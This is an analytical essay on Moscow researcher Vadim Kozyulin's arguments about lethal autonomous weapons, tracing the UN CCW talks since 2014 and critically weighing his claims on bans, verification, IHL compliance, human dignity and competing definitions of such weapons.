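# Vadim Kozyulin on lethal autonomous weapons and Russia's stance in the UN weapons talks

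## Kozyulin and the first years of the Geneva talks

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is the UN's working name for weapons that find and attack targets without human participation, though states have not agreed on a definition. Since 2014 governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on particular kinds of arms. Many of those governments want a new treaty to ban or restrict LAWS, but Russia opposes one. Vadim Kozyulin, a security researcher in Moscow, has written and lectured on the subject since 2016. Like Moscow, he holds that a ban would fail and that existing law already covers these weapons, but his case is not identical to the government's.

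### His posts

Kozyulin graduated in 1990 from MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, and served in the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry before moving into journalism. Since 1994 he has worked with the PIR Center, a non-governmental institute in Moscow that studies arms control, and he is now a consultant there and a member of its executive board. He also holds an academic post at the Diplomatic Academy, which trains diplomats for the foreign ministry. The PIR Center's biography, *Vadim Kozyulin*, lists three other roles related to LAWS. He sits on the State Duma's expert council on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought. He was a member of the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers that worked from 2017 to 2022. He is also an expert in the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE),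 which is run by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

He has also represented Kazspetsexport, Kazakhstan's state arms exporter, in Russia and worked closely with arms-exporting companies in the former Soviet Union and beyond, according to the author's note in his *Искусственный интеллект в военной сфере* (2019) ("Artificial intelligence in the military sphere").

Nothing in Kozyulin's published biographies suggests that he ever negotiated for Russia. The PIR Center's version mentions an unofficial Russian-American dialogue and more than 300 publications, so it would probably also mention a seat on a national delegation. When the PIR Center held a round table on military robots, Kozyulin chaired it, and the foreign ministry sent an official, Andrey Grebenshchikov, to give Russia's view. Kozyulin may still have advised a delegation at some session, but he speaks as a researcher,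 and his statements do not commit the Russian government.

It is still too strong to call Kozyulin independent. His employer belongs to the ministry whose position he discusses, and the Duma council is an official body. His seats on iPRAW and RAISE show that foreign specialists wanted him to take part, but they don't establish his distance from the state. His writing is better evidence. In his 2019 paper, he warned that military technology was drawing humanity into an arms race that would leave everyone less safe. He wanted some country to lead the effort to stop it, as India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru did over nuclear tests in 1954. That goes well beyond the ministry's talking points. Yet in the same paper he accepts without question Vladimir Putin's account that Russia arms only because the United States forces it to.

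### His texts and talks

The PIR Center's name stands on work that Kozyulin wrote alone, work that he wrote with someone else, and at least one discussion that he only moderated. In order of date, his main contributions are these:

- In spring 2016 he published a journal article, "The New James Bond – the Machine with a License to Kill", with Albert Efimov, who headed a robotics centre at the Skolkovo Foundation. PIR Center's *Vadim Kozyulin and Albert Efimov on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016) announced it in May. PIR Center's *Индекс безопасности* (2016), the journal issue itself, names both men on its cover, though under a line from a Soviet tank march instead of the Bond title.
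- On 26 July 2016 he reported under his own name on an arms competition already under way: Kozyulin (2016), in *Military Robotics in the United States, China and Russia*, wrote for a newsletter that went only to members of a PIR Center club.
- The round table on combat robots appeared in the journal's last issue for 2016. PIR Center's *Unrecognized threats of military robots* (2017) names six speakers, among them a lawyer from the Red Cross and a Chinese military academic. Kozyulin was the moderator, so the views in it belong to the speakers.
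- In autumn 2018 he wrote an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. In it Kozyulin sorted the dangers of military AI into three groups: the loss of human control over weapons, damage to the balance between nuclear powers, and too little time for leaders to decide.
- In August 2019 a UN workshop in New York discussed military AI. UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the discussion paper that the organisers commissioned from him, beside papers by an American and a Chinese author.
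- His paper on AI and a new arms race, which he wrote alone, followed that autumn; PIR Center (2019) announced it on 30 November.
- While he still directed the PIR Center's project on emerging technologies, he spoke at a seminar on the law of autonomous systems with Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School. PIR Center gives the day as 31 May.
- On 24 March 2022 he gave a seminar on LAWS and IHL, which PIR Center's *International Humanitarian Law And International Regulation Of The Laws Were Discussed* (2022) summarises.
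- On 2 April 2026 he gave a seminar on military AI and attempts to regulate it. His slides are public: Kozyulin (2026), in *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military artificial intelligence"), ends with seven conclusions, most of them about LAWS.

The later items need some care because slides give conclusions with little of the reasoning, and the English summary of the 2026 seminar by PIR Center (2026) is a rough translation. It twice uses "SALW", the usual abbreviation for small arms and light weapons, where Kozyulin was plainly talking about autonomous weapons.

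*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a long and sympathetic account of Russia's position published by PIR Center, is easy to credit to Kozyulin by mistake. The yearbook's contents list, which PIR Center published the same day, gives Andrey Malov as the author.

### The convention and the laws of war

The CCW covers weapons that may be deemed "excessively injurious" or "to have indiscriminate effects", according to its full title, as given in SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025). The convention is a framework, and its bans and limits are in five protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Campaigners against LAWS often cite the laser protocol because states agreed on it before armies had begun to use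 the weapon. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 60 organisations. In *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies* (2016), she reminded a Moscow audience that the laser negotiations took less than two years.

CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They could not agree to ban cluster munitions, for example, and the states that wanted a ban wrote a separate treaty in 2008, which Russia, China and the United States have never joined. The consensus rule therefore gives states that dislike a proposal good reason to keep it inside the CCW, and states in a hurry good reason to take it elsewhere.

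IHL applies regardless of what states agree under the CCW. Its basic rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and they are easiest to illustrate with the kind of machine Kozyulin shows on his slides.

- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objects. A robotic machine-gun tower on a border must not fire at a shepherd who strays into its sector.
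- Proportionality: the civilian harm that an attacker expects must not be excessive beside the military advantage. Suppose a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area and then crashes into a target, finds a radar on the roof of a full apartment block. The radar is a lawful target, and the strike may still be unlawful.
- Precaution: an attacker must take all feasible steps to spare civilians. If a bridge is empty at night, that may be the hour to strike it, and if a bus drives onto it the attacker must call the strike off where possible.
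- Unnecessary suffering: some weapons are unlawful even against soldiers. In 1868 states renounced small exploding bullets on this ground.

Kozyulin explains the second of these loosely. On his slides, he weighs the means of war against the expected military advantage, leaves out civilians, and adds that a response should be commensurate with the attack. That last idea comes from the law on when a state may defend itself and is not part of the IHL rule. The difference matters for someone who argues that machines can follow the rule.

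Two other provisions come up constantly in the LAWS debate. Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, so an army that buys a munition with automatic target recognition has to determine, before using it, whether the recognition is good enough to tell a tank from a tractor. Each state runs this review itself, with no international oversight or common standard, as Malov concedes in his chapter for the PIR Center. Under the Martens Clause, which the Russian lawyer Friedrich Martens formulated in 1899, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience apply in cases that treaties don't cover. Wareham's campaign invokes it against machines that choose whom to kill, which no treaty mentions by name.

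### From expert meetings to guiding principles, 2014 to 2019

Lethal autonomous weapons reached the UN's agenda through its human rights bodies. In May 2013 the Human Rights Council discussed a report by Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who recommended that states adopt national moratoria on the weapons. Russia's response was more pessimistic than anything it said at the Geneva weapons talks a few years later. According to Wareham, its delegation said that such machines could in future "significantly undermine the ability of the international legal system to maintain minimal legal order".

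That November the CCW's members put LAWS on their programme. The first informal meeting of experts lasted four days in May 2014 and drew 87 countries. Five of them called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Week-long meetings followed in 2015 and in April 2016. The number of countries supporting a ban rose to 14, none of them a leading developer of such weapons. Fifteen states, including Russia, said at the 2016 meeting that LAWS did not yet exist. These meetings were meant only to improve understanding of the subject, but the 2016 meeting recommended a more formal body, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

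The recommendation went to the review conference, which CCW members normally hold every five years to assess the treaty. At a preparatory session in August 2016, more than thirty states supported a GGE, but Russia called it "premature". Because the CCW decides by consensus, Russia could have blocked the group by maintaining its objection in December. It did not, and the conference of 12 to 16 December created the group.

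Under the mandate, the experts were only to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" about options for emerging technologies in this area. Wareham had wanted them to start drafting a protocol. The mandate does not contain the word "negotiate", and Malov, in his PIR Center chapter, lists taking no further action among the group's options. In his 2018 article, Kozyulin added that, according to unnamed "commentators", those present had agreed that force should always stay under "meaningful human control", the disputed idea that a person must keep real influence over its use. The mandate he quotes contains no such commitment.

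The GGE first met in November 2017, and the definition of lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS) was disputed from the start. In a statement dated 10 November, Russia argued that nobody had a working sample of such a weapon, so understanding of the whole class was still approximate and preventive bans or limits made little sense. It also argued that civilian and military systems use the same technology, and that work on LAWS must not hold back civilian technology. *Russia to the United Nations*, a report by the American defence news site Defense One, reported that Russia had announced it would accept no international ban, moratorium or regulation. The passages it quotes from the statement are more guarded.

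Several people who attended complained to the site that the week had achieved nothing and that this suited Russia. One, who would not be named, said the Russians were "not interested in making progress". But they put much of the blame on the chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gil, who let the meeting drift into a general discussion of AI and cut off delegates who wanted to talk about definitions. The report is decent evidence that Russia was content with a slow start, but rather weak evidence that Russia caused it.

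Paul Scharre, an American specialist on autonomous weapons, told Defense One that Russia said the weapons did not exist while its own companies claimed to be developing them. Kozyulin's slides support his point. One of their examples is a combat module from the arms maker Kalashnikov, which says the module's neural networks let it recognise targets and take decisions independently of the operator. The company's marketing claims don't prove that the module works as described, but they make it harder for Russia to argue that there is nothing yet to discuss.

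The group agreed on its first text, a list of ten "possible" guiding principles, at its session of 27 to 31 August 2018. Writing that autumn, Kozyulin considered the key principle to be that military AI must comply with IHL and that liability for its use always lies with a human. The group met again in March and August 2019 and settled on eleven principles, which the CCW's members endorsed that November. Under the new principle, human-machine interaction may take various forms and come at various stages of a weapon's life, provided that the weapon's use complies with international law.

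The first of the other ten principles is that IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and they must work within a responsible chain of command. States should review the legality of new weapons, assess risks during design and testing, and guard against hacking and terrorists acquiring the systems. They should consider whether the technology could help armies obey IHL, and should not treat machines as human. Work on LAWS should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, which is very close to what Russia had asked for in 2017. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

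On his 2026 slides, Kozyulin says the eleven principles recognise, among other things, the importance of human control and the responsibility of states, and he notes that the GGE's documents are only recommendations. His summary slightly overstates the principles on control, since they mention human responsibility and human-machine interaction but not "meaningful human control". They also add hardly anything to what states already owed under existing law, which probably explains why a Russian delegation that wanted no new rules did not block a text on LAWS.

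## Why he thinks a ban would fail and existing law is enough

On a slide from April 2026 headed "Can LAWS be banned?", Kozyulin answers that nobody can ban these weapons or halt their development, and that they will be able to follow international humanitarian law better than people do. In his 2018 article he claimed that existing law is enough, but he has since become less definite about it.

### Four obstacles to a ban

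Kozyulin lists four reasons for calling a ban impossible, all on one slide: lack of trust, impossibility of verification, limited radio communication, and electronic warfare. He doesn't explain them there, but his reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct from his earlier papers and the technology itself.

Trust matters because a state that obeys a ban while its rival cheats may lose a war as a result. In his 2019 article for the PIR Center, Kozyulin described a race in which a country that falls behind may never catch up. In a discussion paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs that year, he said that Russia cannot risk economising on military AI, because saving money now could lead to a catastrophic strategic loss later. A government that believes this will stay out of a treaty if it even slightly suspects that others would cheat.

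Verification is hard because the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a piece of software, which inspectors can't count as they count missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), which wants new binding rules, makes the same technical point in *Позиция МККК в отношении автономных систем вооружений* ("ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems"), noting that many remotely controlled weapons already recognise, track or select targets by themselves. An army might need only a software update or a change of doctrine to let them fire by themselves as well, and it could do that the day after an inspection.

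Armies would want autonomous weapons whatever a treaty said, because radio links are unreliable. A remotely piloted drone needs a link to its operator, but the link weakens with distance and hardly works under water, and an enemy can jam it. A weapon that selects its own targets can keep fighting without a link, so a ban would most hurt the armies that expect the heaviest jamming.

Kozyulin's claim that verification is "impossible" is too strong. Paul Scharre, whose paper appeared in the same UN volume, agreed that software is much harder to observe than ships or missiles, but thought that states might still manage sufficient verification by other means, or for some uses of AI. He also pointed out that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions prohibit making, stockpiling or using the weapons but leave the technology available. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposed secure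 records that would help prove that a person controlled each attack by an armed uncrewed vehicle. Inspectors would then check what somebody did in a particular attack instead of what the software could do. States at war may well refuse to open such records, so the proposal doesn't settle the matter.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Russian forces in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the operator keep control under intense electronic warfare, according to *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum for the website of West Point's Lieber Institute. The cable limits the drone's range, and Kozyulin's point still holds for long-range and underwater weapons.

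All four obstacles are stronger arguments against a ban than against milder rules, a distinction Kozyulin himself drew in 2019. He wrote in the UN paper that the development of military AI "obviously cannot be stopped" but that international regulation was "clearly needed". He proposed that states publish data on new unmanned weapons, on the model of the Vienna Document, under which European states exchange information about their conventional forces. He also proposed that they share data on demonstrations of autonomous weapons and give notice of certain military activities.

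He has not held this position consistently. PIR Center (2022) summarised him as saying at his March 2022 seminar that neither prohibiting nor restricting the development of LAWS seemed feasible, though this may be a loose summary. In 2026 he again spoke only of banning the weapons or stopping their development, and his last conclusion on LAWS left open whether states need legally binding rules.

### Technological dictate

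The four obstacles reflect an older and more general idea, which Kozyulin called "technological dictate" in 2019. He argued that armies have to adopt new technologies, either to modernise old weapons or to build new ones. As operations speed up, commanders have less time to assess a situation and decide. In his account, AI first collects information, then prepares options for a person to choose from. At some stage the person slows the process down, and the decision also has to pass to a machine. Kozyulin saw a sign of this in an American proposal for an automatic system for using nuclear weapons, similar to the Soviet Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand. In the UN paper he added that the handover might be "a purely technical unwitting" decision rather than a military or political one.

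In his 2026 slides, under the heading "technological predetermination", Kozyulin pairs railways, the telegraph and conscription with the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's scheme for a quick victory by encirclement. He also pairs early military aviation with the doctrine of strategic bombing. He treats the railways and mobilisation plans as part of how Europe slid into the First World War.

The pairs show that technology shapes strategy, but they can't show that adoption is unavoidable, because Kozyulin chose only technologies that armies adopted. A fair list would also include chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers, all of which treaties now prohibit.

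In 2019 he didn't think the process was unstoppable either. He thought no existing forum could stop it, though any forum would do for small steps, and that the world lacked a leader. In his view, the United States could take that role but probably wouldn't. Nehru's 1954 call to end nuclear tests is an example of such leadership. India had no nuclear weapons then and could offer only moral authority, yet in 1963 a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than 130 states eventually joined.

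The precedent is narrower than Kozyulin suggests. The treaty left underground tests legal, largely because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections to detect them, and the nuclear arms race continued. States banned the tests they could observe from a distance, which rather supports his point about verification. But they agreed to this one year after the Cuban missile crisis, when trust between the two main parties was about as low as it has ever been. A lack of trust may therefore rule out a complete ban on LAWS but still allow a partial one.

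### Legal rules as tasks for a machine

Kozyulin's second answer is that LAWS could obey IHL "no worse than humans do, and perhaps even better", as the PIR Center put it in 2022. If he is right, a ban would be undesirable as well as impractical. He supports the claim on his 2026 slides with a table that breaks each rule into tasks and lists what a machine would need to perform them.

| Rule | What the machine has to do | What it needs |
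|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Recognise the object | Knowledge of how military and civilian things differ, an image library, pattern recognition |
| Proportionality | Assess the military advantage, determine the means, balance them | The ability to assess military advantage, calculation of means, computing power |
| Precaution | Recognise patterns, assess the risk to civilians, rule out strikes on them | Knowledge of how military and civilian things differ, knowledge of civilians' needs, computing power |
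| Ban on excessive injury | Find the minimum means necessary, rule out strikes on civilians | Computing power |

Distinction is largely a recognition problem when the target is a tank or a warship, but it is much harder when the target is a person. The ICRC (2026), in an August working paper on autonomous weapons that target people, warned of the danger to wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, whom the law also protects. A soldier about to surrender looks much as he did a few seconds earlier, so an attacker has to work out what he intends. An image library also helps less when the surroundings differ from those in its images. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions.

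Proportionality requires judgement, and the table's treatment of it is circular. Kozyulin writes that to assess military advantage, the machine needs the ability to assess military advantage. The value of destroying a radar depends on what the commander plans to do next. It may be very high an hour before an air raid and close to nothing the day after. Even with that information, no formula converts the radar's value into a number of civilian lives. A machine can apply a ratio that somebody has entered, but that person has made the judgement in advance, without seeing the case.

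Later in the talk, Kozyulin's own slides describe an example, the Israeli programs Lavender and Gospel, which help select targets in Gaza. He writes that the software was allowed to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per Hamas fighter, and that the actual toll was 100 or more per fighter. These programs support human decisions and aren't LAWS. But if his figures are right, turning proportionality into a number did not make the attacks proportionate. He doesn't connect this example with his table.

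Precaution involves both recognition and judgement. Noticing a bus on a bridge is recognition, but deciding whether the attack can wait until the bridge is empty takes judgement about the whole operation. The ban on excessive injury mostly concerns the people who design and load the weapon, so the machine has little to do in battle. Ruling out strikes on civilians doesn't belong in that row, because the ban protects soldiers too.

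The table therefore specifies a machine that somebody would still have to build. Elsewhere, Kozyulin lists hallucinations and poor explainability among the faults that make AI dangerous in military use. At the same seminar, according to the PIR Center, the commentator Yulia Tseshkovskaya warned that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one, and that human values are extremely difficult to put into a form that machines can process.

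Governments make the better-compliance argument too, and Kozyulin quotes an American paper from 2018 and a Russian one from 2019. Russia repeated its version in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, arguing that LAWS can reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". The point about errors and stress has force, since frightened and exhausted soldiers do kill people they shouldn't. Counting moral attitudes as a source of harm is stranger, because conscience can also stop a soldier from firing. Kozyulin reported in 2018 that critics worry about autonomous weapons because machines cannot feel sympathy.

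The ICRC rejects the comparison between machines and people. In its 2021 position it argued that people are the users in both cases, so the right comparison is between a person who attacks a target of his own choice and a person who launches a weapon without knowing exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The second person knows less about the attack and will find it harder to limit its effects. This seems the better comparison, but it doesn't quite settle the question. In some narrow tasks, such as shooting down incoming rockets at sea, a machine's speed may matter more than the fact that its user doesn't know exactly when it will fire.

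### The evidence from Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

Kozyulin also said in 2022 that all recorded violations of IHL in recent decades had involved "weapons of the 20th century", and that modern LAWS had made compliance more reliable. In his 2026 slides he supports this with the example of the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. He lists the weapons that, he says, Amnesty International, the HALO Trust, Human Rights Watch and the website Factcheck.kz confirmed were used against civilian objects: heavy artillery, Grad and Smerch rockets, cluster munitions, aerial bombs and Scud ballistic missiles. On the next slide he lists the drones in the war, including the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and several Israeli loitering munitions such as the Harop.

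But the drones weren't clearly autonomous. Crews fly the Bayraktar TB2 by remote control. A Harop can home in on a radar by itself, but an operator can also direct it, and it isn't clear from the slides which happened in 2020. Kozyulin calls the drones "prototypes" of LAWS, which is more careful than his 2022 statement about the record of "modern" LAWS. If they are only prototypes, their record can't establish how LAWS behave.

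The absence of drones from his list is weak evidence that they spared civilians. Kozyulin cites no investigation that found drone strikes in the war lawful. Even a complete list of violations would not show how often each weapon's strikes were unlawful. If artillery fired 10,000 rounds and 100 unlawfully hit civilians, while four of 200 drone strikes did, artillery would account for 25 times as many violations, but a drone strike would be twice as likely to be unlawful. These numbers are invented, but Kozyulin gives no real ones that would rule out such a result. The targets also differed. An army that shells a town and uses its drones against air defences would produce his list however well or badly the drones distinguish civilians from military targets.

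He also cites a remark by Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, that neither he in eight years nor the organisation in 157 had seen a war without violations. This helps Kozyulin's case a little, since it shows how low the human standard is.

Ukraine has since provided a far larger record of drone warfare. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Mako concludes that Russian drone use has undermined compliance with IHL. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in 2024. He cites UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations that describe widespread and systematic attacks, some of them deliberate. He notes that operators have kept real-time control of fibre-optic drones while hunting civilians, a practice now known as a "human safari".

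This is enough to refute the claim that violations involve only twentieth-century weapons. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, because most of these drones had human operators. The casualty figures are also totals, not rates, so they have the same weakness as Kozyulin's list. A defender of LAWS could reply that the human safari proves how badly people behave, but the commanders who order such attacks would also choose the targets of an autonomous weapon. Mako finds Ukraine's use of AI tools more restrained, which suggests that an army's intentions matter more than its equipment. Kozyulin could hardly have known this record in March 2022, but it was available to him by April 2026, when he still used Nagorno-Karabakh to illustrate the claim about twentieth-century weapons.

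### Whether the law has a gap

In his 2018 article, Kozyulin said it was a mistake to think that lethal autonomous weapons had exposed legal gaps that states must close at once. He argued that existing law binds both governments and individuals and lists the rules and restrictions in warfare exhaustively. He reported, but didn't answer, a worry among international experts that governments, which interpret their own obligations, would do so in their own favour.

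Moscow's official argument is very close to this. The Russian Federation (2021) opposed a legally binding instrument in a working paper for the GGE, and in its 2024 submission it saw no convincing reason to modernise IHL or adapt it to LAWS. Kozyulin's 2026 position is more open. He concludes that states must decide whether existing law is sufficient, whether they need binding rules, and which ones. Other Russian scholars go further. Begishev (2026), for example, drafted a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons outright in *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use*.

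Both sides accept that law binds people, not machines. The GGE's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), contains that principle and restates the Martens Clause a few lines later. According to Andrey Malov's chapter for the PIR Center, Russia concludes from this principle that the clause applies only to human conduct, including decisions about how to program and use a weapon, because nobody can demand humanity from a machine. Russia also maintains that humanity and public conscience cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient" ground for prohibiting a weapon.

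Few opponents need to pass the test that wording sets. Human Rights Watch (2018), for example, called a ban both a moral and a legal imperative in *Внять призыву* ("Heed the call"), so its case doesn't rest on conscience alone. Russia's reading establishes who must follow the clause, but not what it permits. If the clause governs the decision to use a weapon, it can also govern a decision to let software choose the victims.

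Malov also argues that states need clear evidence that a weapon can never comply with IHL before they write new restrictions. The early ban on blinding lasers is a difficult precedent for this position.

Russia relies mainly on Article 36 reviews for practical protection. In its 2024 submission, it stresses that states need not publish the results and calls a common mechanism unnecessary. It would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice, within the limits of national security and trade secrets. Malov supports this position but acknowledges that the vast majority of states have no review procedure.

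According to Kozyulin's slides, the neural networks in Kalashnikov's combat module also adapt to their surroundings and use past experience in new missions. If that is true, a second difficulty is that an army could approve one version of the weapon and later send a rather different one into battle.

Kozyulin thinks a ban would fail because states don't trust each other and can't verify what others do. But this lack of trust is at least as strong a reason to doubt that secret national reviews are enough. If a state's neighbours can't trust its signature on a treaty, they have even less reason to trust a review they never see.

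The ICRC doesn't dispute that IHL applies to LAWS, but it objects that their effects can be hard to predict. A commander must be able to foresee an attack's effects to judge whether it is proportionate, and the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The ICRC therefore recommended binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the rest. It observed that most autonomous weapons in service are already used under tight restrictions, attacking objects such as missiles and radars for short periods, usually where there are no civilians. Kozyulin can fairly take this as proof that some autonomous weapons can comply with existing law, but armies chose those restrictions themselves, and existing treaties don't spell them out.

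Human Rights Watch objects that no individual may be held accountable for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. Russia answers that the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible, and Kozyulin said much the same in 2026 when he called AI merely a tool. But convicting that official is harder than naming him. Suppose a commander sends a munition to attack a radar, and it hits an ambulance with a radio mast instead. If he neither intended nor could have foreseen this, a court may find no crime. Russia also invokes the rules on command responsibility, according to the Lieber Institute's analysis, but those rules apply to superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, and a munition can't commit a crime. The state may still owe compensation.

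### Human dignity

Kozyulin's third argument in March 2022 was that human dignity is the "real reason" to consider limiting LAWS, which does not fit easily with his other two. The programme of a Moscow round table the previous December, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), already lists a talk by him on whether the weapons threaten human dignity.

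The dignity objection is that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, and that people should not die by its calculation. Better compliance with IHL does not answer this objection, because even a weapon that followed every rule would kill without anyone deciding that this particular person should die. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told UN News (2025) that the Secretary-General considers delegating this decision to machines "morally repugnant" and thinks international law should ban it.

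Not everyone finds this convincing. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić 2025) examines arguments on both sides. One reply is that killing someone with artillery shows him no respect either, and the gunners may never see him. But with artillery, somebody still decides to fire at that place at that time. Nobody makes that decision when an anti-personnel mine explodes. Many states have banned these mines, though mainly because they harm civilians.

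The sixth conclusion on Kozyulin's 2026 slide is, in full, that ethical norms, human rights and human dignity are "taken into account, but not discussed". This is more likely a summary of Moscow's position, or of how the talks proceed, than a sign that he had dropped his earlier view. The conclusions just before it, on indirect human control, the discretion of states and the CCW as the best forum, closely follow Russia's official papers. Russia's refusal to treat humanity or human rights as sufficient grounds for a ban would also explain why dignity is taken into account but not debated separately. But the list also includes his own opinion that a ban is impossible, and he doesn't mark which views are his and which are Moscow's. The slide is therefore poor evidence that he changed his mind about dignity, and his 2022 statement remains his clearest on the subject.

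## Defining the weapon and keeping people in control

Whether states could ban LAWS depends partly on which weapons the term covers. Kozyulin, the Red Cross and the Russian government define it differently, and they disagree about whether it covers weapons that armies already own.

### Three definitions

In his 2018 article, Kozyulin described LAWS as weapons "capable of hitting land, air and water targets without human participation". He didn't explain what counts as participation. If it includes deploying a weapon and switching it on, the definition covers no weapons, because somebody has to do both for every weapon. The definition would cover landmines if participation meant only involvement at the moment of attack.

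The Red Cross avoids this ambiguity by looking only at what happens after a person activates the weapon. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its sensors measure something such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile". It need not use AI, so mines count, as do the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. A weapon doesn't count merely because it navigates autonomously or locks on to a target that somebody has already chosen.

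Russia put forward its current definition in a 2023 working paper, which Andrey Malov quotes in his chapter for the PIR Center. It covers unmanned technical means, other than munitions, that perform combat and support tasks "without any participation of the operator". Russia's 2018 paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts gave its defence ministry's much broader working definition of an autonomous weapons system. That definition also excluded munitions but included equipment "under remote control by an operator". It would therefore cover a remotely piloted Bayraktar, and remotely piloted armed drones had existed for years. Yet five months earlier Russia had argued that nobody had a working sample of LAWS.

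In 2024 Russia also set conditions for any definition that states might agree on. It should describe types of weapon, allow for future developments and not interfere with civilian robotics, and it should not define LAWS "through functions only". The last condition rules out the Red Cross's approach, which relies entirely on function.

### An air defence system, a sentry gun and the Harop

To illustrate the problem, Kozyulin uses weapons that are hard to classify in his 2026 slides. One slide shows the S-400, a Russian air defence system, alongside ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and a torpedo. The next lists six "precursors" of LAWS, including the Israeli Harop and the SGR-A1, a machine-gun turret from Samsung Techwin and Korea University.

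The S-400 has radars that find aircraft and missiles, a command post that assigns targets, and launchers. A crew runs it, but large air defence systems commonly have automatic modes for attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. A sentry gun covers a strip of ground and can be set to fire by itself or only after an operator approves. The Harop can also work with or without an operator's direction.

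| Weapon | Kozyulin, 2018 | ICRC | Russia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-400 | Covered if it can fire automatically, even if the crew never lets it | Covered only in a mode that selects targets and fires by itself | Not covered, because it has a crew |
| Sentry gun | Covered if it can fire without approval | Covered only when it fires without approval | Covered only if no operator takes any part |
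| Harop | Covered, because it can find and hit a radar by itself | Covered when its sensors pick the target, not when an operator does | Not covered, because it is a munition |

The entries for Kozyulin are based on reading "participation" as taking part in the attack itself. On that reading, his definition is the broadest of the three because it depends on what a weapon can do, not on how an army uses it.

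Kozyulin and Moscow differ most sharply on the Harop. He calls it a loitering munition on his slide, and Russia's wording excludes all munitions, however independently they choose their targets. Two more of the six weapons he treats as precursors of LAWS are also munitions: the American LRASM anti-ship missile and LOCAAS, a small winged weapon designed to search for its own targets. Russia's definition therefore excludes half of his list, and would still do so if the makers of these weapons removed the operator completely.

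The same exclusion protects Russian products. Kozyulin's paper in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs volume, "Militarization of AI", describes two loitering munitions, the KUB and the Lancet, that the Kalashnikov group unveiled in 2019. He wrote that such weapons can "independently detect and attack targets". Russia has since used the Lancet in Ukraine.

There is a good reason to exclude munitions, since many ordinary missiles and torpedoes steer themselves after launch and a careless definition would count them all as LAWS. But the Red Cross solves this problem more precisely by leaving out weapons that merely lock on to a target a person has chosen. Under that definition, a missile fired at a particular ship is not autonomous, but a Harop that searches an area for any radar is.

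Others already apply the term LAWS to loitering munitions. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a post by the campaign group Article 36, quotes a 2021 UN panel report on the war in Libya that described Turkish Kargu-2 drones as LAWS, programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The maker's chief executive answered that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button. Bode (2023) notes that it is hard to verify which mode the drones used. Russia's definition excludes the Kargu-2 whether or not it can attack without an operator.

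### What the definition does to a ban

A narrow definition makes a ban easier to accept but less useful. If states banned LAWS as Russia defines them, armies could keep every loitering munition and every crewed air defence system. They could also exempt a sentry gun by giving an operator a small role in running it. Malov reports the argument that LAWS in the proper sense do not yet exist, which is almost bound to be true under such a narrow definition.

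Russia's definition of LAWS is also hard to reconcile with its advice on control. Russia defines LAWS as working without any participation of the operator, but in 2024 it recommended continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission in an emergency. If monitoring counts as participation, a weapon monitored this way is not a LAWS. Russia could reply that an operator who only watches isn't participating, but then it would have to accept that some supervised weapons are LAWS.

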